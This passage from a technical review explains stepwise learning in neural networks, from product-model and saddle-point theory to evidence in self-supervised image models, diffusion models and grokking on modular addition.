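| 2 | 0.005 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.869 | 0.089 |
| 4.6 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.496 | 0.015 |
| 6.5 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.003 | 0.344 | 0.005 |
| 9.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.186 | 0.001 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.110 | 0.0002 |
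| 18.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.032 | under 0.0001 |

By time 2, the one-layer model's loss has fallen by about 90% and the product model's by less than 1%. Like the product model, the one-layer model learns the three coefficients at different speeds. They are half learned at times 0.7, 1.4 and 2.8, but all three start moving at once and the loss curve is smooth. In the product model, the same differences in speed make the coefficients seem to start at different times.

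That start is only apparent, though, because by time 4.6 the second product has already grown a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.01, while barely changing the loss. The later plateaus in this example aren't quite flat either. Between two drops, the loss still falls at a little under a tenth of the previous drop's top speed.

A small product isn't enough to cause a delay. The equations keep a² − b² constant throughout training, and if C is that constant, the product obeys

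du/dt = v·(S − u)·√(C² + 4u²)

With C = 0 this is the logistic equation again. The steps appear only if both weights start small. If one starts large, C dominates the square root until u becomes comparable to it, and u approaches S without a plateau. For example, starting from a = 1 and b = 0.0001, the product is 0.0001 as before, but the model learns at least as fast as the one-layer model. Nam and colleagues note that in networks with very unequal layers, the layer with the larger weights hardly changes and only the other one trains, which produces lazy behaviour.

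### When steps blur into a smooth curve

In this section, L means ln(S/u₀), not the loss. The half-learning time is about L time constants, where one time constant is 1/(2Sv). The rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes ln 81, or about 4.4 time constants, however small the starting weights are. Smaller starting weights therefore lengthen the plateau without making the drop in loss steeper. The drop only looks steeper because it takes up a smaller share of the run.

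Suppose two modes have the same L, and the slower one learns at r times the rate of the faster one. Subtracting their half-learning times gives a separation of

L(1 − r) time constants of the slower mode

With r = 0.8 and a starting product of about 10⁻¹⁴ for a target of 1 (L = 32), the separation is 6.4 time constants. With the same r and target but a starting product of 0.01 (L = 4.6), it is only 0.9. The two rises, measured from 10% to 90%, stop overlapping when the separation is more than about 2.2(1 + r), which is 4.0 here. The loss therefore falls in two distinct steps for L = 32 and in one smooth slope for L = 4.6. When the faster mode is half-learned, the slower one has reached less than 0.2% of its target for L = 32 and about 29% for L = 4.6.

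The required starting weights shrink very quickly as the modes become more alike. By the same test, the starting product must be below about 0.0014 for modes with r = 0.5, 3 × 10⁻⁹ for r = 0.8, and 10⁻³⁷ for r = 0.95. A task with many modes of similar strength will therefore give a smooth loss curve in practice, even if each mode follows a sigmoid.

Multiplying both starting weights by ten reduces L by 4.6, so larger initial weights shorten the delay in this model. Liu and colleagues, however, induced grokking by increasing the initial weights.

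Nam and colleagues describe an earlier test of whether the product model applies to networks with activation functions. The task combined many "skills", each of which involved deciding whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number (a parity problem). Some skills came up far more often than others. The model had one product ab for each skill, with the skill itself built in. After calibration on the first skill alone, it gave good predictions of when a two-layer ReLU network would learn the others, even though the network did not have the skills built in. Nam and colleagues think the model works here because the skills have such different frequencies that the network learns them at well-separated times, almost as if they were independent. They distinguish this kind of sudden learning from grokking because it involves no generalisation gap.

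### Plateaus as saddle points

When a and b are both zero, both gradients are zero, because each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor. If S is positive, the loss falls when a and b move in the same direction and rises when they move in opposite directions, so this point is a saddle point, not a minimum. Training that starts close to a saddle point moves slowly because the gradient is tiny there.

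Near the origin, the sum a + b grows exponentially while the difference a − b shrinks, so it is reasonable to treat small random weights as if they started out equal.

The three-input example has a saddle wherever at least one product is zero and the rest have reached their targets. Training passes near three of these saddles, and the loss plateaus near each one. The loss is 0.875 at the saddle where no coefficients have been learned, 0.375 where the first has been learned, and 0.125 where two have been learned.

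Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that the same equations describe a linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and the result by another, with no activation function in between. Because the weights interact in complicated ways, they first used the singular value decomposition to split the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs into modes. Each mode links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs, and its singular value measures the strength of the link. If the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and the starting weights are suitably aligned with these patterns, every mode follows its own logistic equation. The singular value takes the place of S, so the time to learn a mode is inversely proportional to its singular value, apart from a logarithmic factor.

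The solution is exact only for those specially arranged starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from small random weights. They trained the networks on 32 items with 1,000 features each, generated from a branching tree so that some distinctions between items were broader than others. Both a linear network and one with a smooth activation function (tanh) followed the predicted sigmoids reasonably well, though the researchers cautioned that the tanh network's agreement probably depends on the problem.

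It is harder to prove that training from random starting weights leads from one saddle to the next. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved the first stage for linear networks of any depth. As the starting weights shrink towards zero, training leaves the saddle at the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if it had one neuron per hidden layer. It then approaches a second saddle, where every weight matrix has rank one, so each matrix passes on only a single direction of its input. The theorem assumes that one mode is strictly stronger than all the others. It holds with probability 1 for up to three layers of weights, but for deeper networks they proved only that the probability is at least one half.

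For the remaining steps, they conjecture that training visits saddles of increasing rank, as if it were finding the best rank-one fit, then the best rank-two fit, and so on until the data are fitted. In an experiment with a four-layer network and a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three, the loss curve had three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. A proof would have to show that training doesn't approach the second saddle from a direction that leaves it stuck there. Random starting weights make this unlikely at the origin, but by the second saddle the weights are no longer random in the same way. In deep networks, the loss also has a different shape around the second saddle than around the first.

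Adding layers makes the first plateau much longer, because each weight's gradient then contains more small factors. If the starting weights have typical size σ, the time to escape from the origin is of order log(1/σ) with two layers of weights, 1/σ with three and 1/σ² with four. For σ = 0.01, these expressions are about 4.6, 100 and 10,000.

Jacot and colleagues also worked out when training is lazy in a network with w neurons per hidden layer and starting weights of variance w^(−γ). If γ is less than 1, a very wide network starts close to a perfect fit and far from any saddle, so it trains lazily and the loss falls smoothly. If γ is greater than 1, it starts close to a saddle and far from any perfect fit, and the plateaus get longer as the width increases. At γ = 1, plateaus can still occur, but their length hardly depends on the width.

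γ also affected generalisation. Jacot and colleagues trained networks to fill in a 30 × 30 matrix of rank one from 20% of its entries. With large starting weights, the final solution had almost full rank and did no better on the hidden entries than predicting zero everywhere. With small starting weights, the test error came close to zero. The networks that learn in steps thus also find the simple solution, and in this task they find it while fitting the training data.

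### From dormant neurons to active ones

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns the saddle picture into an algorithm that also covers two-layer networks with activation functions. The network's output f(x) is the sum of its hidden neurons' contributions. When the initial weights are very small, every neuron contributes almost nothing at first, and Kunin and colleagues call such neurons dormant. Dormant neurons hardly influence one another, and each responds only to the residual r(x) = y(x) − f(x), the part of the target y(x) that the active neurons have not yet fitted.

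They define the utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ as the average product of its output and the residual:

U(θ) = E[f(x; θ)·r(x)]

Here f(x; θ) is the neuron's own contribution, and E is the average over inputs. Gradient descent turns the neuron's weight vector towards directions with higher utility and lengthens it. The vector can turn a long way while it is still tiny, so the neuron can align with a feature before it visibly affects the loss.

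The length ‖θ‖ grows according to

d‖θ‖/dt = κ·‖θ‖^(κ−1)·U

with U measured for a weight vector of length 1, and with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time. The number κ counts how many weights multiply together in the neuron's output when the weights are small. In the product model, κ is 2. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. The active neurons stay fixed while every dormant neuron increases its utility. The algorithm keeps a running total of κU for each one. The first neuron whose total reaches its threshold becomes active. For κ = 2 the threshold is log(1/‖θ₀‖), where ‖θ₀‖ is the neuron's starting length.
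2. The active neurons, including the new one, reduce the loss together until they reach a minimum. This leaves a new residual, and the algorithm returns to the first step.

The first step corresponds to a plateau and the second to a drop. The dormant neurons keep the directions and lengths they have reached, so the next one to activate may have been growing since the start of training. An active neuron can become dormant again if its weights pass close to zero. The algorithm stops when no dormant neurons remain or the loss reaches a local minimum.

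For the three-input example, this recipe gives jump times of 4.3, 8.5 and 17.0, against exact half-learning times of 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4. The estimates are early because the recipe leaves out the slowdown as each product approaches its target. The relative error is about 0.7/L, so it goes to zero as the starting weights shrink.

Kunin and colleagues proved that, for diagonal linear networks, their algorithm gives the same saddles and jump times as gradient descent with very small steps, again in the limit of vanishing starting weights. These networks have one pair of weights per input, like the product model, but the inputs may be correlated. For fully connected linear networks, the match is a conjecture that agrees well with their simulations. They also applied the algorithm to a simplified attention model, and to modular addition, where it predicts the order in which a network learns waves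 of different frequencies. No general proof of the match exists, and the algorithm covers only two-layer networks.

Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepwise, so the theory may apply only in certain regimes. They also suggest that a smooth curve may consist of many small transitions. The calculation with L(1 − r) makes that plausible, but it means that a smooth loss curve isn't evidence for or against the theory. Testing the theory in such cases requires measuring the individual features.

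### Beyond linear networks

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) offer an explanation for why many kinds of network learn in steps. Their explanation applies to any layer whose output is a sum over similar units, such as hidden neurons, attention heads, or convolutional kernels (small filters that a network slides across an image).

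They first proved that the stationary points of a narrow network, where the gradient of the loss is zero, reappear inside every wider network of the same type. Suppose a network with one unit has reached its best fit. If we add a copy of that unit and divide the original output weight between the two, the output is unchanged and the gradient is still zero. The wider network therefore has a stationary point at the same loss, even though it could fit the data better. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle.

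Zhang and colleagues also proved that a wide network can keep behaving like a narrow one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. In many architectures, a unit with zero weights also stays at zero. Such a network has fewer effective units than its width, and it gains more with each step in the loss. At each step, linear networks gain rank, ReLU networks gain kinks in the function they compute, and attention models gain heads.

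These theorems describe routes that training could take. Whether training follows them depends on some parts of the network growing much faster than others. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways this happens.

In linear networks, the data determine how quickly the network learns each mode. Suppose the starting weights have size ε and the two strongest modes have strengths s₁ and s₂. When the weights for the first mode reach a size of order one, those for the second are still about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). In the three-input example, ε is 0.01 and s₂/s₁ is 0.5, so the second pair of weights should have size 0.1 and a product of 0.01, which is the value in the table at time 4.6. If two modes are equally strong, the network learns them together in one step.

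In networks whose units are quadratic in their input weights, such as a simplified form of attention, the starting sizes of the units matter more. Each unit's output is a product of three weights, so κ is 3 and the threshold in the algorithm of Kunin and colleagues is 1/‖θ₀‖ − 1. Units that start at lengths 0.02 and 0.01 have thresholds of 49 and 99, compared with 3.9 and 4.6 when κ = 2. A unit that starts slightly larger by chance can therefore get far ahead of the rest. Steps in such networks need not reflect differences of strength in the data, and the criterion L(1 − r) doesn't apply to them. Zhang and colleagues call their arguments that training stays close to these routes heuristic, so this claim has weaker support than the theorems about the routes themselves.

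Deep networks with ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, are closer to the networks people use. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies how such a network leaves the saddle at the origin. It proves that along the fastest escape direction, the later layers are approximately rank one. In layer ℓ, the strongest direction exceeds every other by a factor that grows at least like the fourth root of ℓ, so a layer has to be sixteen times deeper for the guaranteed factor to double.

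Early layers can have higher rank. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a small example, with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, in which a first layer of rank two escapes from the first saddle faster than any rank-one layer. Wider networks were more likely to find this faster escape. They conjecture that sufficiently wide networks find the fastest escape in general, and that training then passes through further saddles of increasing complexity. Their theorems cover only the first escape.

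Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer ReLU network on MNIST with small starting weights, and it passed two distinct saddles. After the first, each layer had one dominant direction, most clearly in layers four to six. A second direction appeared towards the end of training. A four-layer network had less distinct plateaus. They suggest that ReLU networks, unlike linear ones, may need depth as well as small starting weights before the loss falls in clear steps.

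## The evidence for stepwise learning in image models

The clearest evidence of stepwise learning in image models comes from a 2023 study by James Simon and co-authors, which Imbue describes in plain language. They solved a simplified model of self-supervised learning by hand, predicted when each drop in the loss should occur, then looked for the same pattern in a full-size image network. The simplified model has only one layer of weights, so its steps can't come from multiplying layers together, unlike the steps in the linear networks of the previous section.

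### A loss that contains the weights twice

The model uses a simplified form of the loss in Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method. Let x and x′ be two altered views of one image, and let f(x) and f(x′) be their embeddings, each a list of d numbers. The cross-correlation matrix C records how the numbers in one view's embedding vary with those in the other's. Its entry Cᵢⱼ is the average of fᵢ(x)·fⱼ(x′) over all pairs, counting each pair in both orders. The loss is

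‖C − I‖² = Σᵢ (Cᵢᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first sum falls when the two views agree entry by entry, and the second penalises entries that duplicate one another. If every embedding is zero, the loss is d. The full method also normalises each entry and gives the second sum a weight of its own.

With a linear model, f(x) = Wx, where x is the image's list of pixel values, and

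C = WΓWᵀ, with Γ = average of ½(xx′ᵀ + x′xᵀ)

The model learns the eigenvectors of Γ in order of eigenvalue, largest first. Each eigenvector v is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue γ is the average of (v·x)(v·x′). This is large if the strength of the pattern varies a lot between images but little between views of the same image. Suppose each view is independently flipped left to right with probability 1/2. The difference in brightness between the left and right halves then changes sign at random, so its eigenvalue is zero and the model never learns it.

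Under gradient descent with very small steps, the weights follow

dW/dt = 4(I − WΓWᵀ)WΓ

While W is tiny, the bracket is almost I, and the part of W along each eigenvector grows like e^(4γt). The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue therefore comes to dominate every row of W, and the embeddings spread out along a line. As they spread, the bracket shrinks towards zero for that direction, so W stops growing along it while continuing to grow along the others.

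The equation has an exact solution when the starting weights line up with the top d eigenvectors. If s is the strength of one pattern in W, its contribution to C is u = γs², and

du/dt = 8γ·u·(1 − u)

This is the logistic equation again. A pattern that starts at strength s₀ reaches u = ½ at

t½ = ln(1/(γs₀²) − 1) / (8γ)

For example, with three patterns of eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.25, three embedding dimensions, and s₀ = 0.001, the loss starts at 3 and falls by 1 at each of three times, around 1.7, 3.6 and 7.6. The drops are equal because every unlearned pattern adds 1 to the loss whatever its eigenvalue, so the eigenvalue affects only when the drop happens. In the three-input example of the previous section, stronger modes were learned first and also gave larger drops.

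A supervised one-layer model trained to match fixed target vectors with a squared-error loss has no such plateaus. Its prediction contains each weight only once, so the gradient at W = 0 is generally nonzero and the loss starts falling at once. The Barlow Twins loss compares two outputs of the same model, so W appears twice in C. The gradient of the loss therefore has W as a factor, and W = 0 is a saddle point. The second small factor, which came from a second layer in the product model, comes from the loss here.

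When Γ has more than d positive eigenvalues, many choices of W bring the loss to zero, since learning any d of the corresponding patterns is enough. Starting from small weights, the model learns the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues. This is the zero-loss solution with the smallest weights, and the model reaches it without weight decay. A learned pattern with eigenvalue γ has a final squared strength of 1/γ, so with two embedding dimensions and the eigenvalues above, learning the top two patterns gives a squared weight norm of 1 + 2 = 3, while learning the bottom two gives 2 + 4 = 6.

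Simon and co-authors extended the solution to very wide networks using the NTK. In the lazy regime, each input is represented by its gradients instead of its pixels, and the network learns the top directions of an operator related to the NTK, again one at a time. The loss falls in steps as new directions enter the embedding, so stepwise learning can happen in the lazy regime, at least with this loss. By contrast, lazy training gave a smooth loss curve in the supervised linear networks that Jacot and colleagues studied.

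### From 500 image pairs to ResNet-50

Simon and co-authors tracked the loss and the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the embeddings along one direction, so the number of eigenvalues clearly above zero is the number of dimensions in use. A drop in the loss that coincides with the rise of a single eigenvalue is much stronger evidence of a newly learned feature than the drop alone.

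The simplest experiment trained the linear model on 500 pairs of views from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The loss fell in steps, and the timing of the drops and the growth of the eigenvalues closely matched the formula. A network with one wide hidden layer, which comes closer to the conditions of the NTK argument, also learned in steps.

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on photographs from the STL-10 dataset. They covered Barlow Twins and two methods with quite different losses, SimCLR and VICReg. SimCLR pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart, while VICReg penalises embedding entries that vary too little or that vary together. Imbue reports that the loss fell in steps with all three methods, and that one new eigenvalue rose from zero at each step. The first few directions sometimes encoded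 the hue and saturation of an image's average colour.

The exact solution covers only Barlow Twins. Stepwise learning also appears with SimCLR and VICReg, but this doesn't show that the same equations govern all three methods. In all three, the embeddings start nearly collapsed and the loss pushes them to spread out.

The hidden layers also gained dimensions in steps, at roughly the same time as the embeddings, which makes it less likely that only the last layers were learning. But *λ-JEPA* (Demirel, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about inferring a network's features from its embeddings. Self-supervised methods usually apply the loss to the output of a projector, a small network on top of the main one, and discard the projector after training. In several of these methods, including VICReg, the main network's representation can use few dimensions even when the projected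 embedding uses many.

They illustrate this with a main network that outputs (X, 0), where X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. A projector that turns this output into (X, |X|) produces two uncorrelated entries, with variances 2/3 and 2/9. The embedding then varies along two directions, although the main network's output varies along only one. A rising eigenvalue in the embedding may therefore mean that the projector has started computing a new function of a feature the main network had already learned.

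The hidden layer's dimensions also depend on how the starting weights are divided between layers. In a two-layer linear network without weight decay, training conserves the matrix W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, just as it conserved a² − b² in the product model. Demirel and colleagues show that if this matrix equals λI with λ negative, every singular value of the first layer stays at or above √(−λ). With λ = −0.25, for instance, none can fall below 0.5. The hidden layer then has all its dimensions from the start and can't acquire them one by one, so steps in the output don't always produce steps in the hidden layers.

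Simon and co-authors also compared ResNet-50's learned embeddings with those the theory predicted from its NTK. The prediction captured a bit over half of the learned embedding space. Two unrelated sets of directions would overlap much less in a space with many more dimensions than the embedding, but a large part remains unexplained. They measured the NTK after training, when it could already have adapted to the images. The comparison therefore tests whether the final embeddings fit the final kernel, and can't show that the initial kernel determined what the network would learn. Imbue fairly describes this experiment as "incipient but promising".

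### When the steps run together

To make the steps easier to see, Simon and co-authors started ResNet-50 from smaller weights than usual and used a small learning rate. With standard settings, the network learned directions a few at a time. The embedding eigenvalues then formed two bands, one well above the other, as expected if the network had learned some directions and barely begun on the rest. The criterion for visible steps in the previous section predicts something similar, since larger starting weights shorten the plateaus until neighbouring rises overlap.

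Two bands are weaker evidence for stepwise learning than a staircase, because they could be produced either by many short steps close together or by groups of directions growing in parallel. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to track individual directions through training and check whether each stayed near its starting size until the previous ones had finished growing.

It is unclear how much the starting scale matters under normal training recipes. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied this scale in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. With a low learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent (which uses a small batch of examples at each step), a nine-layer ResNet reached 85.0% test accuracy when its starting weights were at a tenth of the reference scale and 58.6% when they were at 2.5 times that scale. With a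 well-tuned recipe that used a much higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered images, the difference vanished and test accuracy was 94.2%.

The clean steps thus appear in the kind of training where the initialisation scale tends to have the strongest effect. But Das and colleagues studied supervised classifiers and compared the selected networks at the end of training. A tuned recipe could remove the effect of initialisation on final accuracy and still leave plateaus early in training, so their result doesn't settle whether steps are common in practice.

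Imbue suggests that slow late steps are why self-supervised training takes so long. By the formula above, with s₀ = 0.001, a pattern whose eigenvalue is 0.1 takes about twelve times as long to reach half its final contribution as one whose eigenvalue is 1. Imbue proposes to test this by changing the loss or the optimiser so that small directions receive more of the gradient. If the account is right, the later steps should then come sooner. This would also help test what causes a plateau, because one caused by slow late steps should shrink even if the way the network memorises its training images doesn't change.

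The main text of the study by Simon and co-authors doesn't compare training and test curves, so it doesn't measure a generalisation gap or show whether performance on unseen photographs improved with each step.

### Models that start at zero loss

BYOL, a method in which one network learns to predict the output of a slowly changing copy of itself, didn't readily show steps in the study. A more recent theory of a related family of models suggests why a loss that falls in steps may be the wrong sign to look for in BYOL.

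*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). In these models, one encoder embeds a partly masked input, and a predictor network uses the result to predict the embedding that a second encoder gives the full input. The second encoder's weights slowly follow those of the first. The paper treats both encoders as linear and examines whether embeddings that start close to zero will grow.

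Each independent mode feels a drive that makes it grow and a decay that makes it shrink. Let σ be the strength of the decay, μ the ratio of drive to decay, and β the speed at which the second encoder follows the first. The mode changes like e^(λt), where λ solves

λ² + (β + σ)λ + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

A mode grows if μ is greater than 1, because one solution is then positive, and dies out if μ is less than 1. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a mode with μ = 2 grows at a rate of about 0.084 and one with μ = 4 at about 0.226. They take about 82 and 31 units of time to grow a thousandfold, so they leave the collapsed state at different times, as modes do in the Barlow Twins model. But in that model every pattern with a positive eigenvalue eventually grows, whereas here a mode grows only if the drive exceeds the decay.

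The predictor's starting weights can determine whether that happens. The drive is proportional to those weights and the decay is proportional to their square, so halving the weights doubles μ. The modes with μ above 1 also limit the number of dimensions in the growing part of the encoder. Each mode combines a direction in the data with a direction in the predictor. If the growing modes involve three data directions but only two predictor directions, the growing part has at most two dimensions.

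De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the threshold on more than 800 configurations of models for tabular data. They also designed a predictor that initially passes its input through almost unchanged, which improved the results of I-JEPA, an image model, on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Their experiments track effective rank, a count of the dimensions the embeddings use, weighted by how evenly they use them. These results support a theory in which dimensions emerge through separate modes, but a higher effective rank after training isn't evidence that the dimensions emerged in steps.

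A loss curve might not reveal stepwise learning either. In a JEPA, zero embeddings predict zero embeddings perfectly, so the prediction loss is already zero at the collapsed state and has to rise as the first mode grows. New dimensions could therefore appear one at a time without the loss falling in steps. Something similar might explain the BYOL result, since BYOL's loss is also at its minimum when every image has the same embedding, but nobody seems to have tested this. For such methods, the embedding eigenvalues are a better measure than the loss.

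### An order of learning in image classifiers

Most of the evidence from supervised image models is about the order in which networks learn, which is a weaker finding than discrete steps. In the one-layer example of the previous section, the loss fell smoothly, but recording only when each coefficient was half learned would still have shown a clear order.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, investigated which statistics of an image a classifier uses at each stage of training. They built three imitations of CIFAR-10. The simplest drew each class's images from a bell-curve distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real images, so it reproduced only the average image and the way pairs of pixels vary together. The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic.

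Refinetti and colleagues trained copies of a ResNet18 on the real images and on each imitation set, then tested them all on real images. For about the first 50 steps, the copy trained on images that preserved only means and covariances was about as accurate as the copy trained on real images. For the two more realistic sets, this lasted about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Test accuracy in the first 50 steps therefore depended on little beyond means and covariances, and more complicated statistics mattered only later. They found the same order in other convolutional networks and in a vision transformer.

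The numbers 50, 1,000 and 2,000 are the points at which an imitation stops being good enough. They don't show that learning happens in three steps, because a network whose accuracy rises smoothly would also separate from each imitation at some point. The method also can't divide the later stages very finely. No distribution has third-order statistics without also having higher-order ones, so an experimenter can't add one order at a time and look for a corresponding drop.

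Refinetti and colleagues also reproduced the order in a single neuron. Its weights first turned towards the difference between the two classes' average inputs, then adjusted to the covariance within each class, and finally to higher-order statistics. The neuron's decision boundary was a straight line throughout, so learning a more complex statistic only meant rotating that line further, which a neuron can do gradually.

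The order doesn't depend on small starting weights. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet started with large, strongly correlated weights, yet it still learned simple statistics before complex ones when retrained on CIFAR-10, only faster. In the self-supervised experiments, by contrast, the steps were cleanest when the starting weights were small. Evidence that ordinary classifiers learn simple statistics first therefore doesn't show that their learning has plateaus.

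*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested classifiers on artificial images whose low-order statistics matched those of the training set. Across several architectures and datasets, the networks performed well on these images early in training and later lost the ability. This confirms that the networks rely on simple statistics early on. However, later learning in a classifier can change how the network uses what it learned earlier, whereas in the Barlow Twins model a learned direction keeps its strength as the network learns others.

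### An order of learning in image generators

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise, and they are trained to predict the noise that has been added to an image. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained such a network on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and tested it on real images and on imitations with the same means and covariances. For about the first 1,000 steps, its loss was the same on both. After that it did better on the real images, which shows that it had begun to use statistics beyond means and covariances. An experiment on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, showed the same order of learning.

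A simplified version of their model does have a plateau. The network has one weight vector w and has to find a hidden direction v in inputs with d dimensions. Let α be the overlap between the two, which is about 1/√d for random starting weights. To leading order, each training step changes it to

α(next) = α + ηc·α^(k−1)

where η is the step size, c is a constant and k is the lowest order of statistic that reveals v to the network. For covariance k is 2, and α grows exponentially. For a fourth-order statistic k is 4, and the growth rate depends on α³, which is tiny at first. This has the same form as the growth law for dormant neurons in Kunin and colleagues' algorithm, with κ equal to k.

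If we treat the steps as continuous, reaching a large overlap takes a time of about ln(d)/(2c) for k = 2 and d/(2c) for k = 4. With d = 10,000 and the same c, these times are about 4.6/c and 5,000/c. The step size also has to shrink as d grows, so learning the fourth-order statistic takes at least on the order of d³ training examples. Bardone and colleagues prove that this number can fall to the order of d if the simple and complex statistics have correlated sources, so learning the simple statistic can make the complex one much easier to learn.

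The theory explains how a plateau could arise in a diffusion model, but the image experiments show only an order of learning. The published curves are averages over three random starts, and averaging would smooth out any steps that came at slightly different times in each run. The curves are therefore not strong evidence against steps either.

In a larger experiment, *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) tracked a diffusion model with about 120 million weights as it trained on 64 × 64 pixel ImageNet pictures. The researchers generated 10,000 images from each of several versions of the model saved during training. They assessed these images with measures based on the layers of another network, whose early layers respond to local details and deeper layers to the whole scene. They concluded that the model learned local features before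 global composition.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the model's early images had only broad regions of colour and vague structures. By 10,000 steps, the images contained object-like parts that didn't yet form a consistent scene. The final images were realistic and coherent. A handful of saved versions of the model is enough to establish this order, but not whether the changes between them were smooth or abrupt.

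At 10,000 steps, the model had seen each image at most once, so its training loss was in effect a test loss. The lag in learning global structure at that point was therefore not the delay seen in grokking, where a model fits its training set well before it generalises.

Smaller experiments come closer to a discrete change, but they don't show the loss falling in steps. *Do Diffusion Models Learn Semantically Meaningful and Efficient Representations?* (2024) trained models to draw a single blurred spot at a given position and found three phases in the shape of their internal representations, each with a different kind of output. But in the intermediate phase, when the typical error was a spot in the wrong place, the distance between the generated spots and their correct positions shrank gradually. Phases defined by typical errors don't imply that the network jumps from one phase to the next.

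*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studied the order in which diffusion models learn concepts, with further experiments on CelebA. The researchers hypothesised that a sudden change of direction in what a model is learning marks the point when it gains abilities that its ordinary output doesn't yet reveal. Such a change could happen while the loss falls steadily, so it doesn't by itself meet the definition of stepwise learning.

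*Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reported that trained diffusion models settle the layout of an image before its details. This order resembles the sequence during training in some ways, but it occurs while a finished model removes noise with its weights fixed, so it is not evidence about when the model learned either the layout or the details.

There seems to be no published report of a staircase in masked-image models, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) proves that a linear model of this kind can find a hidden direction from a number of examples proportional to the input dimension, in a setting where reconstruction without masks fails. It also shows that drawing new masks during training helps. These results concern how much data the model needs. Since such a model passes its input through an encoder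 and then a decoder, the product argument of the previous section would predict plateaus if both started with small weights. Tracking the loss and the strength of each learned direction at closely spaced training steps could test this.

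## Modular addition learned from part of the data and from all of it

Modular addition allows a closer comparison than photographs do, because networks can grok when trained on part of the addition table and learn in steps when trained on all of it. Researchers also know what the trained networks compute, so they can track each piece of the solution during training as well as the loss.

### Addition as rotation

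Networks that solve modular addition usually treat numbers as angles. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let

w = 2πk/p

The network turns the number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa on the unit circle. Adding b rotates the point by a further angle wb. Adding p rotates it through exactly k full turns, so a + b and a + b − p correspond to the same point, and the network doesn't need a separate step to reduce the sum modulo p.

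The network scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is 1 for the right answer and, when p is prime, less than 1 for every other candidate.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each unit is a turn of about 51.4°, so 5 becomes 257.1° and 4 becomes 205.7°. These add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle of 2, which equals 9 modulo 7. The table gives the scores at frequencies 1, 2 and 3, which frequencies 4 to 6 repeat.

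| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With a single frequency, the right answer already scores highest, but the next-best answers score only 0.38 less. Adding frequencies widens the gap because their peaks coincide only at the right answer. The extra frequencies matter more when p is larger. With p = 113, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

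### Training on 30% of the pairs

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this solution by reverse-engineering a grokked network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs (about 3,830 of 12,769) and the AdamW optimiser with a weight decay of 1. Every step used all the training pairs, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one step. The network soon fitted its training pairs, and test accuracy approached 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

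The finished network relied on five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of the five matching cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its output scores. When the researchers kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the sines and cosines of these frequencies, the test loss halved. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. This is strong evidence that the network uses these sines and cosines, since removing them wouldn't have this effect if its weights merely resembled cosines.

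Because Nanda and colleagues knew the network's solution, they could measure how much of it existed earlier in training. For each candidate answer c, the network's scores form a 113 × 113 table with one entry for each pair (a, b), and a Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of waves in a and b. They used these waves to define two progress measures.

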